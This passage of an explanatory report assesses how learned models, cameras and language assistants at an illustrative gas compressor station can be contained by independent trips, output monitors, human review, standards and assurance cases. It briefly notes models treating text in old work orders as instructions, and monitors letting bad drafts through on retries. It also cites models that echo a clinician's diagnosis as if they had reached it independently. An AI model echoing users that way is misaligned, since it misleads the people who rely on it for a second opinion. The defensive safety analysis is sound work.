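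An independent trip system takes no part in normal control. It has its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve, and at this station it stops the compressor at 72 bar. It can therefore compensate for mistakes in the monitor's design. If the pressure could in fact rise by 0.5 bar per second, the backup alone would not stop the rise until 72.4 bar, so the trip would act first.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

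Suppose a dangerous demand arises once a year, the model misses 10% of them and the trip fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, accidents occur at a rate of 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats two or more safeguards at once. If the model and the trip read the same pressure sensor, a blocked sensor line disables both. Let *D* be the number of demands a year, *m* the share that the model misses, *t* the trip's own failure probability and *c* the share of the model's misses whose cause also disables the trip. Then:

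accidents per year = *D* × *m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *t*]

| Misses that also disable the trip | Trip's own failure probability | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | 0.0011 | 910 years |
| One in 100 | 1% | 0.0020 | 500 years |
| One in 20 | 1% | 0.0060 | 170 years |
| One in 20 | 0.1% | 0.0051 | 200 years |

When one miss in 20 disables the trip, accidents are six times as frequent as the simple multiplication predicts. Making the trip ten times as reliable hardly helps, because most accidents come from the shared cause. Separating the sensors, power supplies and wiring would help much more.

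People can also create common causes of failure. A technician may apply the same wrong calibration to both pressure sensors, and a language assistant that drafts the calibration steps for both could make the same error in each set.

Engineers cannot show from field data that *c* is small enough. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one miss in 1,000 disables the trip would take 3,000 misses during which the trip worked every time. At one miss every ten years, that would take 30,000 years. Engineers therefore have to base the case for independence on the design, by tracing everything the two systems share.

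### A network with a list of its own errors

Engineers can sometimes find every error a model will make in advance and store the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The full system, ACAS X, derives its advice from a table of scores. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while current flight management computers offer about 512 MB. A neural network can replace the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

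The researchers trained small networks on the whole table, ran them on every entry and stored the correct advice for each entry a network got wrong. In operation, software first checks this list of exceptions for the current situation and uses the network's answer only if it finds no match. The training data can double as the test data because the network has to memorise a complete table, not generalise from a sample.

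The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of the entries in the turning system and 97.77% in the climbing system. Including their lists of exceptions, the two systems occupied 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, respectively. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the combined output would still match the table everywhere, so the network's accuracy affects how much memory the system needs but not its safety. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the aircraft needs one per second.

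The method works only where someone has a complete table of right answers, and no such table exists for camera images or for requests to a language model. It also checks only that the output agrees with the table, so it does not detect bad advice in the table or a wrong altitude reading.

Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the points in the table. Software rounds each real situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate between points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that covered continuous regions, but only with fixed speeds and the aircraft already at their closest.

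Size is a further obstacle. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, while the aviation standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A full climbing system would have about 130 million situations in each of its parts, compared with 4 million in the study. If the exceptions grew in proportion, they would need almost 7 GiB. The researchers propose a more compact format that could reduce that to roughly 430 MiB, but this would still fill most of a flight computer's memory.

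### What can contain each family

The fixed limit on the conventional vibration switch already contains errors in the station's vibration model well, because a cheap device can measure the sign of danger directly. A similar limit, such as a rule that crews replace every bearing after 20,000 hours, can contain errors in a forecast of remaining life. Fixed limits help less with a crack that hardly changes the vibration until the part breaks.

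A camera image has no equivalent limit, so designers can instead add sensors that work on other principles. A light curtain reacts when anything interrupts its beams, and a pressure mat reacts when someone steps on it. Neither has to recognise a person. The sensors should fail for different reasons. Darkness affects a second camera as well as the first, and dust can obstruct both a camera and a laser scanner, but a pressure mat works in darkness and dust.

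How the system combines the sensors matters as much as how reliable each one is. Suppose the camera misses one entry in 1,000 and a mat independently misses one in 100. If either sensor can stop the shaft, the system misses one entry in 100,000. If both must detect the person before the shaft stops, the system misses about one entry in 91, which is worse than either sensor alone. Designers may be tempted to require both because doing so reduces false stops.

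The strongest restriction on a language model is to let it read but not act. A looser one is to let it choose among approved procedures. The model returns a procedure number, and software displays text that engineers have already checked. This prevents the model from leaving a valve out of a procedure, but it can still choose the procedure for the wrong compressor.

When the model has to write new steps or commands, software can check them. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes syntactic, semantic and predictive monitoring. At the station, a syntactic check could reject any draft that names a valve the station does not have. A semantic check could use the piping drawing to find every route by which gas can reach the compressor, then reject any draft that leaves a route open. This would catch the missing valve V-3 if the drawing is current. A predictive check could estimate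 whether an agent's next steps are likely to restore power while a permit is still open.

When a draft fails a check, the system can either prompt the model again or decline to answer. Retries need a limit. If a monitor misses 5% of bad drafts and the model keeps producing bad ones, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is about 40%, assuming independent misses. Ferrando sets out a research agenda and does not test a system. He warns that predictive monitors may be too slow for real-time use, and that certification rules would have to accept evidence gathered during operation.

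Simple limits cannot catch a false explanation. Suppose valve V-3 leaks after technicians have isolated the compressor, and the pressure gauge climbs. The assistant says that sunlight is warming the trapped gas, which is plausible but wrong in this case. Its explanation contains no command to block and no valve name to look up. The station needs a rule that applies regardless of the explanation, such as forbidding anyone to open the pipe while the reading is climbing.

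### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also reject inputs that differ too much from the training data. For sensor readings, a range check on each value is a start, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose shaft speed and vibration normally rise together, with a correlation *r* of 0.9. Let *a* and *b* be their distances from average, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the correlation:

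distance² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

If both readings are two standard deviations above average, the distance is about 2, which is unremarkable. If vibration is two above and speed is two below, the distance is about 9. A range check would give the same result in both cases, even though the model's training data contains hardly any examples of strong vibration in a slow shaft.

Software applies this calculation to numbers from one of the detector's inner layers because raw pixels are unsuitable. The threshold is hard to set because one that flags just 0.1% of normal frames would flag about 2,600 a day at 30 frames per second. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but adds delay.

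Such a monitor detects fog or a dirty lens, which change the whole image, better than it detects a technician in an odd position. A person 37 pixels high takes up so little of the image that the distance may barely change. The detector's confidence score is a poor substitute for the monitor, because a network can give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training data. Developers can test the monitor only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they have thought of.

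Simpler checks can detect some camera faults. If software cannot find a marker painted on the far wall at its usual position in the image, something has moved, blocked or blinded the camera. If two successive frames match in every pixel, the video has probably frozen, because sensor noise normally changes a few values.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is less useful for language models. Almost every request has new wording, so novelty is a weak sign of danger. Familiar wording can also be dangerous, as when "isolate the compressor" is ambiguous because the station has two.

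### Alarms that people ignore

Many safeguards depend on a person responding to an alarm. Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, and most of the resulting alarms are false. People then respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

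Experiments can measure how much false alarms change behaviour, which self-reports cannot. In the experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants tried to detect hazards in moving road scenes with the help of warning sounds. In the first experiment, the warnings sometimes failed to sound when there was a hazard. In the second, they also sounded when there was none, and participants ignored them at both high and low reliability. These results are relevant to predictive models because such models also produce warnings that might be wrong.

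Other simulator studies differ on how closely people's responses follow the reliability of warnings. One found that false alarms had a benefit, because people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed something. The station's planner might likewise inspect bearings more carefully after losing trust in the model, but the owner would then be paying for an unused model. Fewer than two in 100 alarms were true in the earlier worked case, so the owner should expect some alarms to go unanswered.

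### Watching a camera that is usually right

Reliable systems cause the opposite problem, because their errors are too rare to hold a person's attention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites evidence that people cannot stay attentive for hours while waiting for rare, unpredictable events. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. A guard who watched the station's camera feed for errors would see the system miss a person about once every five years.

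Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

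When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Even the very experienced radiologists were therefore wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which is a high error rate for a medical product. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch because radiologists would expect it less.

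The effect can be smaller for very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. However, the readers were studying still images, not watching a live camera.

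### Accepting fluent advice

Training people to question a language model does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations.

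Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

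Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, who had AI training, used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

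The ratings could be less useful outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Language models trained on similar text may naturally make some of the same mistakes, which is another common-cause failure. A green light on a shared mistake would make it more convincing.

A person and a model may also not be independent of each other. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that when a clinician types a diagnosis into a chat, the model can repeat it as though it had reached that diagnosis independently. The answer then looks like a second opinion but only repeats the clinician's own.

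Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a language model's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the model's assessments. But the comparison does not show how they would have handled a serious error by the model.

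### Whether explanations help people catch errors

People might catch more errors if they could see the reasons for an output. For predictive models, feature attributions divide a score among the inputs. If the station's model reports a low risk mainly because the vibration reading is low, the planner knows to check the accelerometer. For images, a heat map colours the regions that most affected the output. Language models can write explanations or cite documents.

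*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed such explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians who were shown feature attributions and decision rules accepted the model's classification in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong.

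In a mammography pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists often looked at heat maps but seldom used numerical attributions. They were wrong 72% of the time when they consulted a wrong AI suggestion, and showing them explanations did not significantly change their errors. This evidence applies only indirectly to maintenance planners, who work with fewer and more familiar inputs.

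In the largest of these heat-map tests, 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of respiratory failure in real cases with chest X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also used deliberately biased models. One predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

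Radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* generally became less accurate when they saw a heat map, and improved again once they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. A heat map would be even less useful for the station camera's most dangerous error, missing a person, because there would be no detection to explain.

A model's written reasoning can improve people's decisions without helping them reject its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when it was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

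| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 reasoned step by step as when it gave a diagnosis alone. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. Step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, perhaps because radiologists were more willing to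 accept right answers. The list did worst, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage people from considering others.

Citations can also both help and mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

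Physicians were more likely to follow the model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought a source supported it. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time with apparent support and 34.0% without. When the model was wrong and the physician right, they kept their own answer 34.8% of the time with apparent support and 92.0% without, though these two figures rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. Writing down a correct answer first did not stop physicians from abandoning it. Physicians also judged the support themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already found the answer plausible.

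If the station's assistant writes 100 drafts a year and two are wrong, a supervisor who catches 92% of the errors would miss about one every six years, while one who catches 34.8% would miss more than one a year. The station could measure its supervisors' actual catch rate by planting known errors in drafts and withdrawing those drafts before they reach a technician.

Explanations designed to provoke disagreement look more promising. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies that found a safety benefit used such explanations, and one of them presented contrasting arguments. In an experiment with 628 people, Gajos and colleagues found that explaining how the AI's choice differed from the user's likely choice improved people's own decision-making skills more than a one-sided justification did. Better skills should help people catch errors, but decision-making skill is not a direct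 measure of error detection.

An explanation can also make an output easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. At the station, conventional software could list every pipe and cable that the drawing shows entering the compressor, and put the valve or breaker from the assistant's draft beside each one. If the draft omitted V-3, the supervisor would see a blank next to the bypass.

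## Industrial equipment: functional safety standards, law and the assurance case

Finding the missing valve makes one draft safe, but before the camera can replace the guard, the compressor station's owner has to convince an assessor that the whole arrangement will keep working for years. In industry, the rules for this evidence come mostly from IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it. *AI at work* (2021) lists IEC 61511 for the process industry, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machine controls.

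### Failure targets and how software meets them

IEC 61508 sets a range of failure rates for each safety integrity level (SIL). The range applies to the probability of failure on each demand if a function has to act no more than once a year, and to dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
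| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard also sets a lower limit on the failure targets engineers may claim for a single system. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of the software part of the third edition, gives this limit as 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Simple equipment may do better, but the committee considers these figures the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

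With 200 entries a year, the station's camera belongs in the right-hand column. If it alone stopped the shaft and missed one entry in 1,000, it would fail about once every five years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is more than twice the worst rate SIL 1 allows. The owner's earlier target of one missed entry in 1,000 years works out at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, near the strict end of SIL 2. (The station's figures are illustrative, and the calculation counts every missed entry as a dangerous failure.)

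Testing cannot establish most of these rates. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets even the upper limit of SIL 2 takes 3 million hours of testing without a failure. The IEC accepts that nobody can in general calculate the probability of systematic failures, which are the only kind that software has. The standard therefore allows engineers to claim that a safety function meets its target if they have met all of the standard's requirements, which draw on industrial experience and judgement.

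Software development must follow a fixed sequence. Engineers specify the safety requirements, design the software, write the code, test each module, test the modules together and validate the result against the specification. The methods become more rigorous as the required safety integrity rises.

A neural network breaks this sequence in other places besides the missing specification. TR 5469, the 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, lists "non-separability" among the obstacles to verification. In conventional code, an engineer can separately test the module that reads a door switch, but the camera's network has no group of weights that deals only with crouching people and could be tested in the same way.

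A project that cannot meet all the requirements can claim the target only by counting failures, which for most targets would take centuries. This leaves a learned model in a worse position than conventional software, even if the two fail equally often.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI systems by this difficulty. When ISO/IEC published the report, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The report's example classification has two scales, the first of which grades the role of the AI.

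| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related electronic system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but cannot make its decisions, for instance because it only runs diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop the system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps to develop the system, but the function cannot make decisions automatically |
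| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stays outside and is separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The second scale grades the technology in three classes, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing techniques. Those techniques are not fully sufficient for class II, and they do not work for class III.

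The next table applies both scales to the compressor station. The placements are an analysis of the published definitions, not an official classification.

| Model and role | Usage level | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration model that advises the planner | C | II, or I if a few physical relationships justify it |
| Camera that sounds an alarm while the guard is in place | C | II or III |
| Camera that stops the shaft in place of the guard | A1 | II or III |
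| Language model that drafts isolation steps | C or D, read literally | III |

The vibration model is at level C because the vibration switch has to act less often when planners use the model to replace bearings in time. ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The camera's class depends on whether engineers can find additional methods to make up for what existing standards lack, which is more plausible for a fixed camera in one building than for a detector meant to work anywhere. Removing the guard would move the camera from level C to A1, even if its model stayed the same.

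Even specialists can disagree about the levels. Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. One model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with error bounds. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If it does reach that concentration, a conventional system shuts everything down automatically. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because the shutdown works independently of it.

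Yet the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, which matches ISO/IEC's example of level C. A false forecast of safe conditions could also delay an operator and make a shutdown more likely. The shutdown system would respond to each demand in the same way, which supports level D, but it might face more demands. The forecast and the shutdown system also read the same sensors, so one bad reading could both mislead the operators and disable the shutdown. At level D, designers can apply existing risk-reduction measures and update the model during operation, so placing the forecast there too optimistically gives them less reason to look for these problems.

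The gap is larger for the language assistant, because the usage levels refer to electronic safety systems, whereas technicians isolate a compressor with valves and padlocks. A literal reader could assign the assistant level D because it cannot affect any electronic safety function, even though a valve omitted from its draft could kill someone. However, TR 5469 includes non-technical measures in its definition of functional safety, so the owner should grade the assistant by the harm a bad draft could cause, whatever level the table gives it. If the station used the same model to write code for the pressure trip, that use would probably be level B1.

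### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition, will refer to the technology classes but leave most of the detail to other documents. National committees finished voting on Part 1, the general requirements, on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and on Part 3, the software requirements, the same day. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

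The British standards body BSI published the scope of an earlier draft. In that draft, Part 1 covers class I software, but covers class II only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it includes only a note that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. Part 3 lists all three classes without these conditions and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. If the stricter wording remains, engineers will have no way to achieve an integrity level for class III software.

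TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, began as a single document and now has three parts. ISO/IEC describe Part 1 as requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gave information. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design, develop or verify safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance, and its scope covers all types of AI but only machine learning in detail. ISO/IEC assigned it to a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 contains examples.

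TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*), and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. IEC 61508 could therefore appear in 2027 with class II requirements that depend on an unpublished document.

Publication would not settle how much evidence is enough. Anton Alexeev, a safety engineer at the consultancy Gofore, considers it an open question how much statistical testing such algorithms need. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), he expects the subject to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

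### Guidance on AI in operational technology

While the standards committees worked, CISA published voluntary guidance for plant owners in December 2025, together with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance uses the Purdue model, which divides a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process.

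| Plant level | Equipment | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
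| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, agents and analysis of exported data |

Predictive models therefore appear mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The table describes typical uses and does not prohibit others. The table assigns no level to cameras, so the owner of a vision system has to determine its level from the equipment it controls.

A system's plant level shows how far it is from the equipment on the network, but a system far from the equipment can still contribute to an injury. The station's language assistant could run on the business network, with no connection to any controller, and a technician would still take its draft to valve V-3. CISA and partners recommend sending data out of the plant network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. That would stop the assistant, or an attacker controlling it, from operating a valve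 directly, but a supervisor could still sign a bad draft.

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They say AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate and give operators false information. They offer no test data for either claim.

The evidence supports the conclusion better than it supports these reasons. Error rate alone does not clearly rule out language models. SIL 1 allows a function that seldom acts to fail on up to one demand in ten. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, which used questions that people find easy, GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try. The questions were not about gas compressors, but the results show that the best models of late 2026 make fewer simple mistakes than was assumed in 2025.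 Predictive models and cameras also give operators false information, yet the agencies do not advise against them in the same terms.

A stronger reason is that nobody can show that a language model's error rate on a test will hold in the plant. Users phrase requests in ways that no test set covers, suppliers replace models, and a model can treat a sentence in an old work order as an instruction. A language model would also need to answer in time. Deciding whether to trip the compressor requires comparing one pressure reading with one number. Because conventional logic does this in milliseconds and engineers can verify it completely, using even a nearly perfect language model for that decision would add risk and no benefit.

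The advice covers decisions, but the second reason applies equally to recommendations. The agencies' main safeguard is a person who approves important actions, but the experiments with radiologists and physicians show that people often accept wrong advice. CISA and its partners recognise that over-reliance can cause operators to miss information and lose skills, and they suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses.

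Their worked example shows how easily a project can overlook the danger of missed failures, which can injure people if a generator breaks apart. In the example, a fictional company wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company requires false alarms to be rare and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example lists is premature replacement, and it sets no limit on missed failures. An owner who copied the example for the compressor's bearings would need to add that limit.

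Other, more directly useful recommendations are that owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and include AI failures in their emergency procedures. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which products contain AI, report signs that it gives improper advice, and let the operator switch the AI off. These terms matter most for purchased models, because the supplier may learn of a fault first.

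### European machinery and AI law

Guidance is optional, but manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union have legal duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as machinery with such systems built in.

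The station's camera would be a candidate if it stopped the shaft. A light curtain that did the same job could take the easier route of internal assessment by its manufacturer if it fully complied with the relevant harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to show that a product meets the law. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, as Gofore points out, so following it does not by itself provide that legal benefit.

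The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It could cover only models that keep learning in service, which would exclude a camera whose weights stay fixed, or it could cover any behaviour that came from training. There are strong safety reasons for the broader reading, since missing specifications and unfamiliar scenes cause problems for fixed models too. An owner who fits the camera to an old compressor may also take on a manufacturer's duties, because the Regulation imposes those duties on anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety.

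The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of rules. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that must be independently assessed under certain EU laws. A separate high-risk category covers safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity, which could include systems at a gas compressor station. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, though aircraft come under a different arrangement.

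The Act's deadlines have been less stable than its duties. The original Act set August 2026 for systems in critical infrastructure and August 2027 for safety components of products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and negotiations on amendments continued in 2026. Amendments can also change how supervision of machinery is divided between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated texts for both the dates and the division of duties.

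### Whether duties depend on the method or the use

In all these rules, the use determines how much safety is required. A person beside the shaft needs the same protection whether a camera, a light curtain or a steel fence provides it, and IEC 61508 derives the failure target from the hazard. The method determines which evidence counts and who has to check it. For example, the camera and the light curtain follow different routes, and the draft of IEC 61508 distinguishes between class I and class III software.

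Some rules depend only on the type of model. The OT guidance singles out language models, and a new medical specification on machine learning from ISO (2026) excludes them. Such rules are simple to apply and reflect a shortage of accepted evidence, but they can be wrong for individual systems. For example, a language model that chooses among 20 approved procedures is easier to contain than a camera that monitors a public road.

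Engineers cannot measure whether a system meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so an assessor has to judge the process that produced it. The right process for a neural network differs from the right one for written code, so rules that consider both use and technique, as TR 5469 does, fit the problem better than rules based on either alone. Supporters of rules based purely on use argue that the law should state a result and let engineers choose the means, so that it does not become outdated with each new technique, but this approach depends on being able to measure the result.

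### An assurance case for the camera

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It suits learned models because it does not prescribe a fixed list of techniques. Each claim is broken down into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the assurance case that covers a learned model. Each of its six stages has its own activities and an argument template that the team completes. For the person-detecting camera, the stages could run as follows, with illustrative numbers.

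1. The team sets the scope. People walk at 1.6 m per second and the marked zone begins 4 m from the shaft, so someone could reach it in 2.5 seconds. The shaft takes 1.5 seconds to stop, which leaves the camera one second. A pressure mat that fails on one entry in 100 provides independent protection, so the camera may miss one entry in 2,000.
2. The team turns this into requirements for the model. It must detect a person within one second in at least 1,999 of 2,000 entries and place them within 20 cm of their true position. It must do so for people who stand, crouch or lie down, in every light level the building has, and with a stated amount of dust on the lens. Safety engineers and technicians check that these conditions match the work.
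3. The team specifies and collects data. AMLAS asks whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Office photographs would fail on relevance, and a set without anyone lying down would fail on completeness. Labellers need a rule for a boot that sticks out from behind a pump. The team keeps separate data for training, for checks during development and for final verification.
4. Developers train the model and record their choices, including the type of network, the confidence threshold and the versions they rejected. If they accept more false stops to catch more crouching people, the record gives the reason.
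5. People who did not train the model verify it on data that the developers have never seen. At least 6,000 independent entries without a miss would support the required rate with 95% confidence. The verifiers also report results for each posture and light level, so that a good average cannot hide a weak condition.
6. Engineers install the model and test the whole chain from lens to brake. They check that the real building matches the assumptions from the earlier stages, and add monitors for a frozen picture or a displaced camera. Any miss in service goes back to the stage whose assumption it contradicts.

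The stages repeat. If verification shows that the model misses people carrying panels, for example, the team may have to return to the data or even the requirements. An assessor can use the finished argument to trace a claim such as "the camera detects crouching technicians" to the pictures and test results that support it. This provides some of the traceability that the network's weights lack, although it links claims to data and statistics instead of code.

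AMLAS organises evidence but does not set a pass mark, and a well-organised case can still be wrong. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe. A team that wants to remove the guard has a similar motive to find favourable evidence. The assessor should therefore spend as much time looking for postures or light levels missing from the tests as checking the tests in the file.

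### Applying the method to a bought-in language model

AMLAS assumes that the team can influence how the model is made. The station's owner buys access to its language model from a supplier, so several AMLAS stages have no clear counterpart in this case.

| Stage | What the station can do for its language assistant |
|---|---|
| Scope | Define the hazard: a technician opens a pipe that still holds gas |
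| Requirements | Require each draft to close every route for gas, but not list every possible request |
| Data | Check its own drawings and manuals, but not the supplier's training data |
| Training | Nothing, apart from any fine-tuning of its own |
| Verification | Test drafts for its own equipment, but repeat the tests after each update |
| Installation | Limit the model's access, fix its version and check every draft |

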